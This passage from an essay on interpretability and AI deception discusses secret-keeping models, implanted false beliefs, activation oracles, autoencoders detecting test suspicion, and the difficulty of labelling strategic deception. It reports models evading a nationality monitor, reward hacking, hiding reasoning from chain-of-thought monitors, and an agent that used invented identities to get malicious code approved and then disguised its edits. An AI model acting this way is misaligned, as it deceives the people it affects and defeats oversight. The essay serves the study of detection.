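When users ask how much iron they need, the training answers recommend 18 milligrams a day for women and 8 for men. To check that the model had learned the gender and not just these answers, the researchers gave it 400 new questions, each with one answer that was right for women and another that was right for men. A model that guessed at random would get about 200 right, give or take 10, so even 240 correct answers would be strong evidence that it knew the gender. The gender model did about as well as the original model when the original's prompt stated the user's gender. When told to hint at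 any word of its choice, the word-game model hinted at its secret word. The third model followed encoded instructions that were not in its training data.

The experiment depended on this behavioural trace. A model that says it cannot determine the user's gender may be withholding the fact, or it may have failed to learn it in training. If training had also removed every difference between the answers for women and those for men, questioning the model could not have distinguished the two cases. Activations could not have distinguished them either, because the experiment was testing whether tools that read activations work. Experiments of this kind can therefore study only secrets that affect a model's behaviour. Their results do not extend to a machine that hides a belief as completely as Putnam's super-super-spartans hide pain.

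These secrets still show in the models' behaviour because training suppressed only one kind of behaviour. The gender model learned to refuse direct questions about the user's gender, but gender also affects its advice about diet, clothes and health. An interpretationist can explain both the advice and the refusals by ascribing a belief that the user is a woman and a wish not to say so, since, as Chisholm and Geach pointed out, how a belief affects behaviour depends on the desires that go with it. Ascribing the belief is justified because it predicts the advice, but the case for the wish is weaker because a trained reflex would produce the same refusals.

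The gender model's advice could instead come from a tacit pattern. Its users are all women, so a fixed habit of writing for women would produce the same advice. A fixed habit could not explain the behaviour of the model with encoded instructions, because those instructions change from one prompt to the next.

Some models withhold facts even though no researcher trained them to do so for an experiment. Developers in China train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests and similar subjects, but occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers are evidence that the models encode the facts they usually withhold. The models were also nearly as good as an uncensored model at recognising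 which of their own answers were false.

### What an auditor could find

Cywiński and colleagues had another language model, smaller than the one withholding the secrets, try to uncover them. They gave this auditor one exchange and the kind of secret to look for. For the word and the gender, the table gives the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and the table gives a judge's rating, out of 100, of how close the best guess was in meaning to the actual instruction.

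| Prompt to the secret-keeper | What the auditor had | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | The exchange alone | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary request | The exchange and the best internal tool | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct question about the secret | The exchange alone | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct question about the secret | The exchange and the best internal tool | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
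| Direct question about the secret | The exchange and the best input-output method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The internal tools read activations from a middle layer and gave the auditor either a list of words the activations pointed to or short descriptions of their features. The same tools gave almost no help with the original models on ordinary requests, so they were picking up something the training had added. The gender model's activations contained signs of the user's gender even while it refused to answer, which counts against the explanation by habit.

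The table slightly overstates how well the internal tools work, because it shows only the best one for each secret. On direct questions about gender, the best tool led to correct guesses 87% of the time, and the other three between 58% and 66% of the time. An auditor facing an unknown secret would not know which tool to trust.

Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs did better. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, "My secret is:", and let it continue. In another, they had it write the user's next message, which often revealed the secret because the model had learned to refuse only as the assistant. A fixed tendency to write "female" could not explain the success with gender, because the scores average copies trained on each gender and it would be right only half the time. Neither method changes the weights, so the model already had the ability to reveal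 the secret, and its refusals hid this.

The secret word was much harder to extract. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English word, and they had more success when they asked for the word in another language. The training had largely masked the word rather than the fact, which the model could still express in other ways.

Internal tools also did badly when the model was asked directly about the word. According to Cywiński and colleagues, a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the word. This fits Chalmers's distinction between lasting beliefs in the weights and passing judgements in the activations. A probe's failure to find the answer during a refusal is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

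### Whether implanted facts are believed

A model that acts on a fact may accept it without believing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference between acceptance and belief. They gave models 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They drew on Dennett, among others, and asked whether a model used the false fact in related tasks, kept to it under pressure, and represented it internally the way it represents true ones.

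Researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact in a model: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights that store an association, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true.

The tests checked indirectly whether models used a false fact. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment repairs. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually used the false fact in such tasks, while edited models seldom did. The results so far did not distinguish the effects of a persuasive prompt from those of thorough training.

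The researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to criticise a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up under this pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept it, unless it was one of the most absurd, and longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on simple questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its answers, so the trained models were apparently doing more than pretending.

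The prompted models look more like the guide who treats the ice as thin for the children's sake. They accept the fact for the conversation and drop it when asked what they really think. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to take facts from the prompt more seriously. They believed those facts more firmly than ordinarily prompted models do, but still gave way when someone pushed back over several turns.

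The internal tests were less decisive than the behavioural ones. An ordinary truth probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, both in models trained on documents and in prompted ones. It did not detect the difference that had appeared after a few turns of argument. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller model implanted with 20 false facts and 20 true ones. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

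A model may believe a falsehood even when a probe can detect it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the strict probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. Similarly, a person might remember a true story as strange without doubting it.

In one case, a model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An access table can record both behaviours, and Schwitzgebel would probably class this divided behaviour with Geraldine's divided opinion of her son.

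### Questioning activations in English

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer.
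2. They give the oracle a prompt with a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Is this statement true?"
3. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h. They first scale v to the length of h, so the result is h + |h| × v/|v|.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Its tasks were to answer questions about the target's instructions, to classify texts, and to predict the words just before or after the recorded ones. None of the activations used in training came from a model with a secret.

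When Karvonen and colleagues applied it to the secret-keeping models, it still found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. It scored 59 on the encoded instruction, compared with 52 for the earlier tool, but having the model write the user's next message still worked far better, scoring about 97.

Putnam's argument about decoding brain waves relied on the decoding scheme being simple. An oracle, however, is a language model and can write coherent English about anything, so its fluency is no evidence that an answer came from the activations. Researchers instead look for answers that are right more often than guesses would be, which they can check only when they already know the fact being withheld.

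Another test shows that an oracle can miss much of what a model has learned. The researchers taught models the tastes and nationalities of 100 fictional people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle questions such as what that person's favourite food was. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

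Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrongly. It never learned to express uncertainty, so it tends to give an answer even when the activations don't support one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle naming it. An oracle's failure to mention a secret is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

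### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle also needs someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses three copies of a language model. The target stays as it is. The verbaliser learns to turn the target's activations into text, and the reconstructor learns to turn the text back into activations. Each step of training goes like this:

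1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record one activation h, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages of description.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a closer match.

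The error for one activation is |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) ÷ (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the description to be readable English, so the researchers began by training the verbaliser and reconstructor on summaries that Claude had written. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from the style of the summaries. Claude had been asked to write these by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, which may partly explain why the verbaliser later writes as though it were reporting thoughts.

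In the toy network, a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a description names the right attitude. The hidden unit h is +1 when the ice ahead is thin. A reconstructor that had learned that "thin" goes with +1 could recover this value exactly from "the network believes that the ice is thin", "the network is pretending that the ice is thin" or "the network hopes for thin ice". All three descriptions would get a perfect score, even in the idle network, where h affects nothing.

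Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same objection to descriptions of real models. Suppose a description includes the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, so the claim about the model's decision could be false without lowering the score. Testing that claim would require changing the activation and seeing whether the model stopped softening the news.

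A small experiment supports this worry. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It picked the right description over one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single claim changed, it picked the right one only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases. That is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing (the standard error was 6.7 points), so the reconstructor may not have detected the false claims at all.

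Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves report similar errors. The verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. For a passage about the records of a Korean dynasty, it named a historical source that the passage did not mention. It got general themes right more often than details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of such errors by changing the training reward. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but claims about what the model intends or suspects cannot be checked this way.

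Autoencoders can still recover a withheld fact. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an autoencoder the difference between the activations of a word-game model and those of the original model. They recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. The comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

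### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The best-known use of these autoencoders concerns a belief that researchers did not implant. Companies test how models behave in invented situations, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. The autoencoder's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

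Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 evaluations for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description showed awareness of being tested. They designed the grading to ignore descriptions that merely recognised the format of a task. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of the evaluations, and in seven of these the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations.

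These percentages depend on the number of points sampled. If each description had the same independent probability f of showing suspicion, the share of responses with at least one suspicious description among 50 would be 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰. A share of 26% then requires an f of only 0.6%, or about one description in 170, while a share of 1% requires about one in 5,000. These figures are rough because suspicion probably clusters in certain passages, but they show that 26% does not measure the model's confidence. Comparing the shares in tests and real use is more informative. The sampling can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, suspicion appeared in the model's output more often than the autoencoder detected it.

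The researchers had no independent record of what the model believed, so they varied things that should affect its suspicion that it was being tested. They compared tests with real use. They also took a direction associated with being tested and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. Detected suspicion rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations they tried. They then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Detected suspicion fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

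Some internal state clearly varies with whether the model is being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that a state that tracked only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed the same three checks. The steering result is the weakest of the three as evidence of belief, because adding the topic of testing to the activations should make a description mention testing regardless of what the model believes.

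### What a reading adds to the intentional stance

An internal reading of the gender model mostly confirms a belief that can already be inferred from its behaviour. Anyone could work out which gender the model assumed by comparing its advice with advice for men and for women, and one multiple-choice question about the user's chromosomes might be enough. The reading is useful because it can reveal the assumed gender even when the model refuses to answer.

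Auditors examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents that described 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. The model had then learned to act on 47 of these preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. According to Anthropic, when auditors could not search the training data, they found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. The researchers had placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had located a related feature, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model could not have done.

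Knowing the motive would allow new predictions, for instance that the model might also act on the five remaining preferences. But in that experiment, the autoencoder helped auditors explain the odd behaviours they had seen without significantly increasing the number they discovered. An interpretationist would also want it to help predict others.

A reading of a model's internal state can also suggest what changing that state will do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the autoencoder's description of the model's activations, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made odd answers more common than a random change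 did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model has a belief about the reward before it chooses. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new line in the prompt, and that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer. These possibilities predict different behaviour in other tasks. A model that believed even numbers would lose points should advise another player to avoid them, but a mere tendency to write odd numbers would not lead to that advice.

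Behaviour is least able to show when a model suspected something. Researchers could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but the question might create the suspicion by prompting the model to combine clues for the first time, as in Stich's case of the portraits. A secretive model might also lie. An activation recorded before anyone asked avoids both problems, although the verbaliser may draw inferences of its own.

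Suppose a reading of a model's internal state suggests that it suspects a test while it solves a chemistry problem, and the model would give the same answer without that suspicion. The suspicion is idle if it would affect nothing else the model might do. But if the model would delete a user's files once it was convinced that nobody was testing it, the suspicion matters, and the reading is evidence about behaviour that the test did not reveal.

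The three checks on suspicion measured how the autoencoder's readings changed but did not compare those changes with changes in the model's behaviour. Researchers could sort responses by whether the autoencoder detected suspicion, rewrite the prompts to be more realistic, and see whether the model's behaviour changed more in the cases where suspicion had been detected. If it did, attributing suspicion to the model would predict behaviour that the original responses alone did not.

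## Telling strategic deception from error and reflex

A model that suspects it is being tested and doesn't mention it may be hiding the suspicion, or the subject may not have come up. To call the silence strategic deception, an investigator has to show that the model was trying to give someone a false belief in order to bring about an outcome. This takes evidence of the model's beliefs and goals. A model that misinforms people because it is mistaken isn't deceiving them strategically, and neither is one that has merely learned to produce a false sentence on cue.

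### Belief as one hidden number

The single number that Smolin and Wilder infer from a model's answers to 16 prompts about a case is the best behavioural measure of belief so far. Call it z, the model's degree of belief that, say, a patient has kidney disease. They assume that the responses have nothing in common apart from z. When response j is a choice between two actions, such as screening the patient or not, the equation is

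logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model recommends screening, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The method estimates αⱼ and βⱼ for each prompt from training cases, and keeps βⱼ positive so that a stronger belief always makes the recommendation more likely. When the response is a stated probability, the method assumes that its average is z.

Suppose a prompt tells the model to screen anyone whose chance of disease is at least 20%, and β is 3. A model that follows the instruction will be equally likely to recommend screening or not when z is 0.2, which makes α about 4.16. It will recommend screening 95% of the time if z is 0.4 and 8% of the time if z is 0.1.

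For the most capable models, predictions from z put most pairs of cases in the right order and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the responses.

Some of the prompts posed the same decision in three ways. One gave a threshold of 20%, another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. Someone who maximises the expected result should act at the same degree of belief in all three. For the strongest models, z is more than a summary of how they respond to one wording, because an equation fitted to some of these versions and domains accurately predicted choices in others. The equation did much less well for weaker models, which often accepted the bet only at a higher degree of belief.

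### What a consistent pretence would do

The equation has no term for whether a model is sincere. Suppose a model believes that a patient has a 40% chance of disease but wants its users to think the chance is 10%. It might act as if the chance were 10% in everything it does, or it might give the lower figure only when someone asks for the probability. The table shows how often each kind of model would recommend screening, with β again set at 3.

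| Prompt | Believes 0.4, candid | Believes 0.1, candid | Believes 0.4, feigns 0.1 throughout | Believes 0.4, understates only when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Screen if it is at least 5% | Over 99% | 90% | 90% | Over 99% |
| Screen if it is at least 10% | Over 99% | 50% | 50% | Over 99% |
| Screen if it is at least 20% | 95% | 8% | 8% | 95% |
| Screen if it is at least 33.3% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 70% |

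The model that feigns 0.1 throughout responds exactly like one that believes 0.1, so the method will estimate z at about 0.1 for both. More prompts would not help if the pretence covered them too. The predictions would stay accurate, because thoroughly feigned responses are as consistent with each other as sincere ones.

A model that understates its probabilities but bases its decisions on its actual estimates is easier to catch. If it understates them for only some patients, its stated probabilities will predict its decisions badly. If it cuts the odds to a sixth for every patient, its stated probabilities will still predict its decisions, because the fitted α adjusts for the difference. But a model told to act at 20% will appear to act at 4%.

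Smolin and Wilder compared fitted thresholds with the instructed ones for three models, and the strongest model came closest to following its instructions. They also tried describing each belief with two numbers, only one of which was tied to the stated probability. If a model sometimes reported one belief while acting on another, its behaviour should have been easier to predict with both numbers than with one. For nine models in three domains, the second number made almost no difference. This is some evidence that the models acted on the beliefs they reported, though nobody had given them a reason to hide anything.

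Checking the responses against the facts would not expose a model that pretends thoroughly either, because a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would also recommend too little screening. To tell pretence from error, an investigator would have to change what the model stands to gain by pretending and see whether its estimate of the risk changes.

### From stick insects to poker players

We also have to distinguish deception from reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale that biologists use for deception in animals. Its highest level, called complex or tactical deception, corresponds to strategic deception.

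| Level | Living example | Machine example | What happens if the target's beliefs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator trained to fool a classifier produces convincing fakes | Nothing |
| Conditioned | An opossum plays dead when threatened | A model gives wrong answers to any user called Alice, because researchers trained it to | Nothing, as long as the cue is there |
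| Strategic | A poker player bluffs | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor result will get it deployed | The deceiver adjusts or gives up |

The masked toy network is at most a case of conditioned deception, because nothing in it represents what the watcher will conclude.

Telling the upper two levels apart takes experiments. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, that supports the simpler explanation.

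Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that presents the same difficulty. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues would expect a habit, because the task was so narrow. One test would be to tell the model that no monitor will read the summary. If it had been concealing its reasons, it could then state the nationality openly, but if it had only picked up a habit, the harsh descriptions should continue.

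The distinction matters because developers have other remedies for the lower levels. For example, they can measure flattery from a model's outputs and train it away without settling whether the model means to mislead anyone. But a strategic deceiver might recognise that it is being measured and behave well until the measurement ends.

### Fiction and changes of mind

Language models readily play roles, and researchers who want examples of deception often write a role that calls for it. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a description of its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that everything was safe. Under MASK, this reply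 would count as dishonest because it contradicts the prompt, but it reads like fiction, and the model may have been playing a character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Three rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from actual applications. When asked to guess the job of the prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Such questions may create the suspicion they are meant to detect. The stage directions are better evidence because Gemini wrote them before anyone had asked.

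In another experiment, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, but then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. This suggests that the wrong letter was a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction about format, rather than a lie told for a good reason. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may instead have been trying to deceive the user and then revealed the deception.

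A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, hoping to make it lie about its identity. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, though strong evidence against it sometimes worked. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop role-playing nearly always made the model identify itself as Gemini again. They concluded that Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its answers were honest mistakes.

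They considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, and rejected this because telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. That isn't conclusive, since "you are Qwen" may simply be a stricter instruction than "pretend to be Qwen". Slocum and colleagues found that models usually gave up facts implanted by a prompt when someone argued against them, which suggests acceptance more than belief. Gemini's firmness suggests belief more than acceptance, but a model has little independent evidence of which company made it.

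Many tests of lying establish what a model believes in one conversation and count it as lying if it says something different in another. Smolin and Wilder give a further reason to doubt this method. They had two models reason about the same case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations without being dishonest in either.

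### Two unknowns out of three

Smith and colleagues, like Dennett, ascribe beliefs because doing so predicts behaviour. They picture beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing any two helps an observer work out the third. With animals, an observer can usually assume a desire, such as food or safety, and infer the belief from the action. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so the observer knows only the action.

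The agent's assurance to the president shows how much this leaves open. At least four explanations fit the same words.

| Explanation | What the model believes | What it is trying to do | A change that would test the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The documents are secure | Inform the president | Make the evidence of a breach plainer: the answer should change |
| Reflex | Nothing that affects the answer | Nothing | Say that the president already has a full account: the denial should continue |
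| Role-play | The scene is fiction | Write a convincing scene | Ask it to stop playing the part: it should drop the denial |
| Strategic deception | The documents may not be secure | Keep the president from finding out | Say that the president already has a full account: the denial should stop or change |

Each test has weaknesses. A competent novelist would also have the agent change his story once the president knew, so telling the model about the president's account doesn't separate strategic deception from role-play. Asking the model to drop the role might separate them, but a determined deceiver could claim to have been acting all along. Any change to the prompt may also alter the model's beliefs about the scene as well as its chances of being believed. A single exchange will rarely show which explanation is right, but an explanation gains support, as any ascription of belief does, when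 it correctly predicts the results of many such changes.

Conversation makes the task harder because a model that only writes text has no other behaviour to compare with its words. When someone claims not to know where the money is and then goes to fetch it, their action shows that they were lying. If a chatbot asserts something in one reply and denies it in the next, there may be no reason to treat either reply as better evidence of what it really believes.

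### Why a detector needs agreed examples

Developers would like to detect strategic deception even when a model's behaviour looks innocent, and the usual proposal is a probe on the model's activations. To test a detector, developers need transcripts that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't have such transcripts.

Wrong labels can systematically favour the wrong detector. A test might have 100 transcripts labelled honest and 100 labelled deceptive, of which 80 are really role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A detector that flagged only the 20 cases of strategic deception would agree with 120 of the 200 labels, or 60%. A detector that flagged only the 80 cases of role-play would agree with 180, or 90%. Developers who relied on these scores would choose the role-play detector, which would miss every case of strategic deception.

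Mixing strategic deception with reflexes has a similar effect. A trained response to the name Alice may have nothing in common internally with a plan to mislead someone, so a detector could be excellent at finding one and useless for finding the other. The doctors in Putnam's polio example could at least begin with patients whom everyone agreed were ill, but research on strategic deception has lacked a comparable set of agreed cases.

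Even perfect labels would not be enough if the deceptions had nothing in common inside the system. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a lookup table, a variant of Block's machine. Suppose someone records a language model's replies, including some lies, to a huge number of prompts and stores them under scrambled addresses. When a prompt arrives, the table converts it into an address and prints the reply stored there.

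An internal detector can examine only the addresses and how the table retrieves each entry. Retrieval works the same way for lies and truths, and the scrambling removes any pattern from the addresses. If 5% of the entries are lies, the detector will still give a new entry a 5% chance of being a lie after studying a million labelled ones. A person could catch the lies by reading the entries, but only by using their own knowledge of the subject.

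The table itself doesn't seem to deceive anybody. It only repeats replies composed by a model, and that model did the deceiving, if it was trying to mislead, just as Block's programmers did the thinking for his machine. But the example still shows that a detector depends on the deceptions having something in common. A more realistic worry is deceit as a tacit pattern, produced by a search through possible replies. Smith and colleagues think this exact mechanism is unlikely in today's language models, though models that reason internally instead of in words might come closer to it.

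### Ways round the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these difficulties, and conclude that all are useful but none is enough.

Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to establish what it intended. This would cover most deception. A model can also mislead people with carefully chosen truths, but follow-up questions would make that harder, and the detector could check the answers. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They would need to separate lies from mistakes, decide whether an actor's lines count as false statements, and find out whether a prompt has changed the model's beliefs. For a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger, it isn't obvious whether the model knows the answers are wrong or has learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

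Training a model to deceive doesn't supply agreed examples of strategic deception either. A model that learns to lie more often may have acquired only a reflex. Researchers can implant a belief and train the model to deny it, but they must then confirm that it holds the belief, and the better it hides the belief, the less evidence they have. The secret-keeping models avoided this problem because their secrets also affected other behaviour, which makes them the most promising version of the approach.

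Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can check it without strategic examples, and that a company would want evidence before pausing a product because a detector had raised an alarm. Results from Ying and colleagues give some reason for caution, since probes that did well on several kinds of truth performed close to chance on two new sets of lies.

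Researchers can also study what models do when nobody has asked them to deceive. Agents that write code and use the internet act as well as talk, so their actions can contradict their words. One common kind of misconduct is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it. Reward hacking is the kind of definite target that Smith and colleagues recommended, because people can often establish from the record whether a model cheated. However, the result doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone, and much reward hacking may be closer to the behaviour of the dog at the door.

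An incident in July 2026 makes it much harder to maintain that models do not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, which Smith and colleagues had thought quite possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks and had given them internet access. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When someone pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

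This goes well beyond a conditioned response. The agent chose its methods to suit a particular person and changed them when somebody became suspicious, which is what the dog's owner would look for. Nobody had told it to deceive people. Role-play is the most serious alternative explanation, since the agent was taking a test and might have thought that the project was part of it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent, a version of Claude Mythos, went back and forth in its written reasoning about whether the setting was a simulation. It eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. An agent that continues to deceive people for gain after concluding that the setting is real is no longer just playing a role.

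The incident is the best candidate so far for an example everyone could accept. But a handful of such cases would provide little evidence of a detector's reliability. If a detector misses a share m of all strategic deceptions, its chance of catching n independent cases in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a detector that misses a quarter of all cases. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need about 300 cases without a failure. The cases would also have to be varied, since 300 fake identities from one agent would be much the same test repeated.

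### Labels from written reasoning

Much of the evidence about the agent came from what it wrote while deciding what to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. When that text contains a plan to mislead someone, an investigator rarely has to guess at the beliefs and desires behind the act. Smith and colleagues considered it sound to call such cases strategic deception in the models of 2025, which could do little complicated planning without writing it down.

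The labels are biased, though, because every example marked as deceptive contains words about deceiving. A probe trained on these examples may learn to recognise those words, and it will do just as well on a test set labelled the same way. If a model deceives without writing about it, the example will be labelled honest, and the probe will learn not to flag such cases.

How much this matters depends on how often deceivers write down their plans. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive and that honest models never write such plans. If deceivers write them 95% of the time, 5 of the 905 transcripts labelled honest will be deceptive. If they do so half the time, 50 of 950 will be, so an "honest" label will be wrong about ten times as often. A written plan will still be good evidence of deception, unless the model is playing a role, but the absence of one will be much weaker evidence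 of honesty.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

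Mathematics may be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking, and both times are estimates of difficulty. But a person seldom needs close to 40 minutes to decide how to dodge one awkward question. A model could now easily do the reasoning for a deception of that size without writing any of it down, though it probably could not do so for a campaign of several days against a software project.

AISI also asked models to leave specified things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this unprompted. The ability alone makes transcripts harder to label, because a model that writes down no plan may have had none or may have left it out.

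*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that written reasoning will become less informative as models become more intelligent. It found that models reason better without writing as their underlying ability to predict text improves, and that later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving.

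### Reading activations instead

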